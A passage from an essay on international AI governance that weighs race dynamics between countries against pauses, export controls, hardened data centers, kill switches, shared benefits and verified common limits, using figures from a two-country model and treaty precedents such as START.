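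Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would let people learn which developments are frightening and stop them. That works only if the leader will stop when a rival becomes frightened. Transparency is therefore safer with an agreed limit that prevents the alarming discovery. Inspections can also help an attacker choose targets, a danger that Gan's model leaves out.

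**Open publication.** Publishing capability research immediately would end the contest among companies, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, but foreign rivals would get the findings too. This might ease a lagging country's fear of falling hopelessly behind, but it would also let a country that broke a pause catch up faster, leaving the leader less time to respond. Publishing only safety research would avoid this problem, but companies would still have as much reason to hurry.

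Merging a country's leading developers into a single national project would end the contest among them, and the merged organization would take all of their losses into account. But the merger could provoke the attack that Katzke and Futerman warn about. A common rule for private companies would reduce the domestic race without signaling a bid for dominance. It would not remove all suspicion, because foreign governments may see private companies as arms of the state. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

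**Export controls.** A longer lead can give developers time to be careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China and have "only a limited period of time" to secure their position. A Chinese official could read that as a warning that China's own time to act is running out.

Gan's model suggests that controls can help an agreement up to a point. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The deal needs at least 6.9 months, so neither country would keep to a pause even at the start. But a pause would also fail if controls left the follower so weak that the leader could win within six months of breaking the deal, because the follower would not have time to respond.

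**Hardened data centers.** Dispersing, hiding and protecting computers discourages an attack, but it also makes a deal harder to enforce through sabotage and keeps inspectors from counting hidden chips. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends hiding and hardening AI facilities, while Plan A would make new ones easy for the rival to find and destroy. The first approach makes sense without a deal and the second makes sense under one, but a country switching to the second would have to expose its data centers before it knew that the deal would last.

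A kill switch could also tempt its holder to use it in a crisis. In Fearon's $100 example, no peaceful split satisfies both sides when whoever strikes first has a 75 percent chance of winning. Two governments holding each other's switches could face the same problem if pressing first brought a large advantage. They could reduce the temptation by designing the system so that shutting down one side's data centers automatically shuts down the other's.

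### Measures that help with both dangers

A verified common limit addresses both free-riding and shifting power, because everyone slows down and nobody pulls ahead. In Gan's two-country model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 27 percent if both pause for 12 months and keep doing safety research, and to 7 percent if they pause for 24 months. These figures hold only if the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes its transition to AI better than the best human scientists. If the other country's less careful program continues to the end, the chance is 79 percent even after a 24-month pause. A common limit would therefore have to keep binding the slower country, or commit both to the same safety standards. Restricting only the leader can raise the global risk, because the follower catches up during the most dangerous part of the transition.

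The agreement would also need terms for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear arms. It lasted 15 years, allowed five-year extensions and required six months' notice of withdrawal. In Gan's model, a follower needs 5.7 months to catch up after a two-year pause, so six months' notice would be just long enough. But governments do not always follow the exit procedure, as when Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor treaty, in 2023.

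Sharing the benefits of AI could also help with both problems, because it would weaken the contest to be first and give a lagging country more to lose from war. As with any side payment, the leader would have to hand over something valuable early, such as access to its systems or computing power located in the lagging country.

Governments can prepare for a limit before they agree on one. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. The two governments could also use this channel to warn each other about accidents, so that neither mistakes one for an attack. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would later add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost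 of each new data center. Astral Codex Ten estimates that developing the hardware would take one to two years. If governments waited for an alarming breakthrough before starting, development could take longer than the 12 months a rival needs to catch up with Gan's paused leader.
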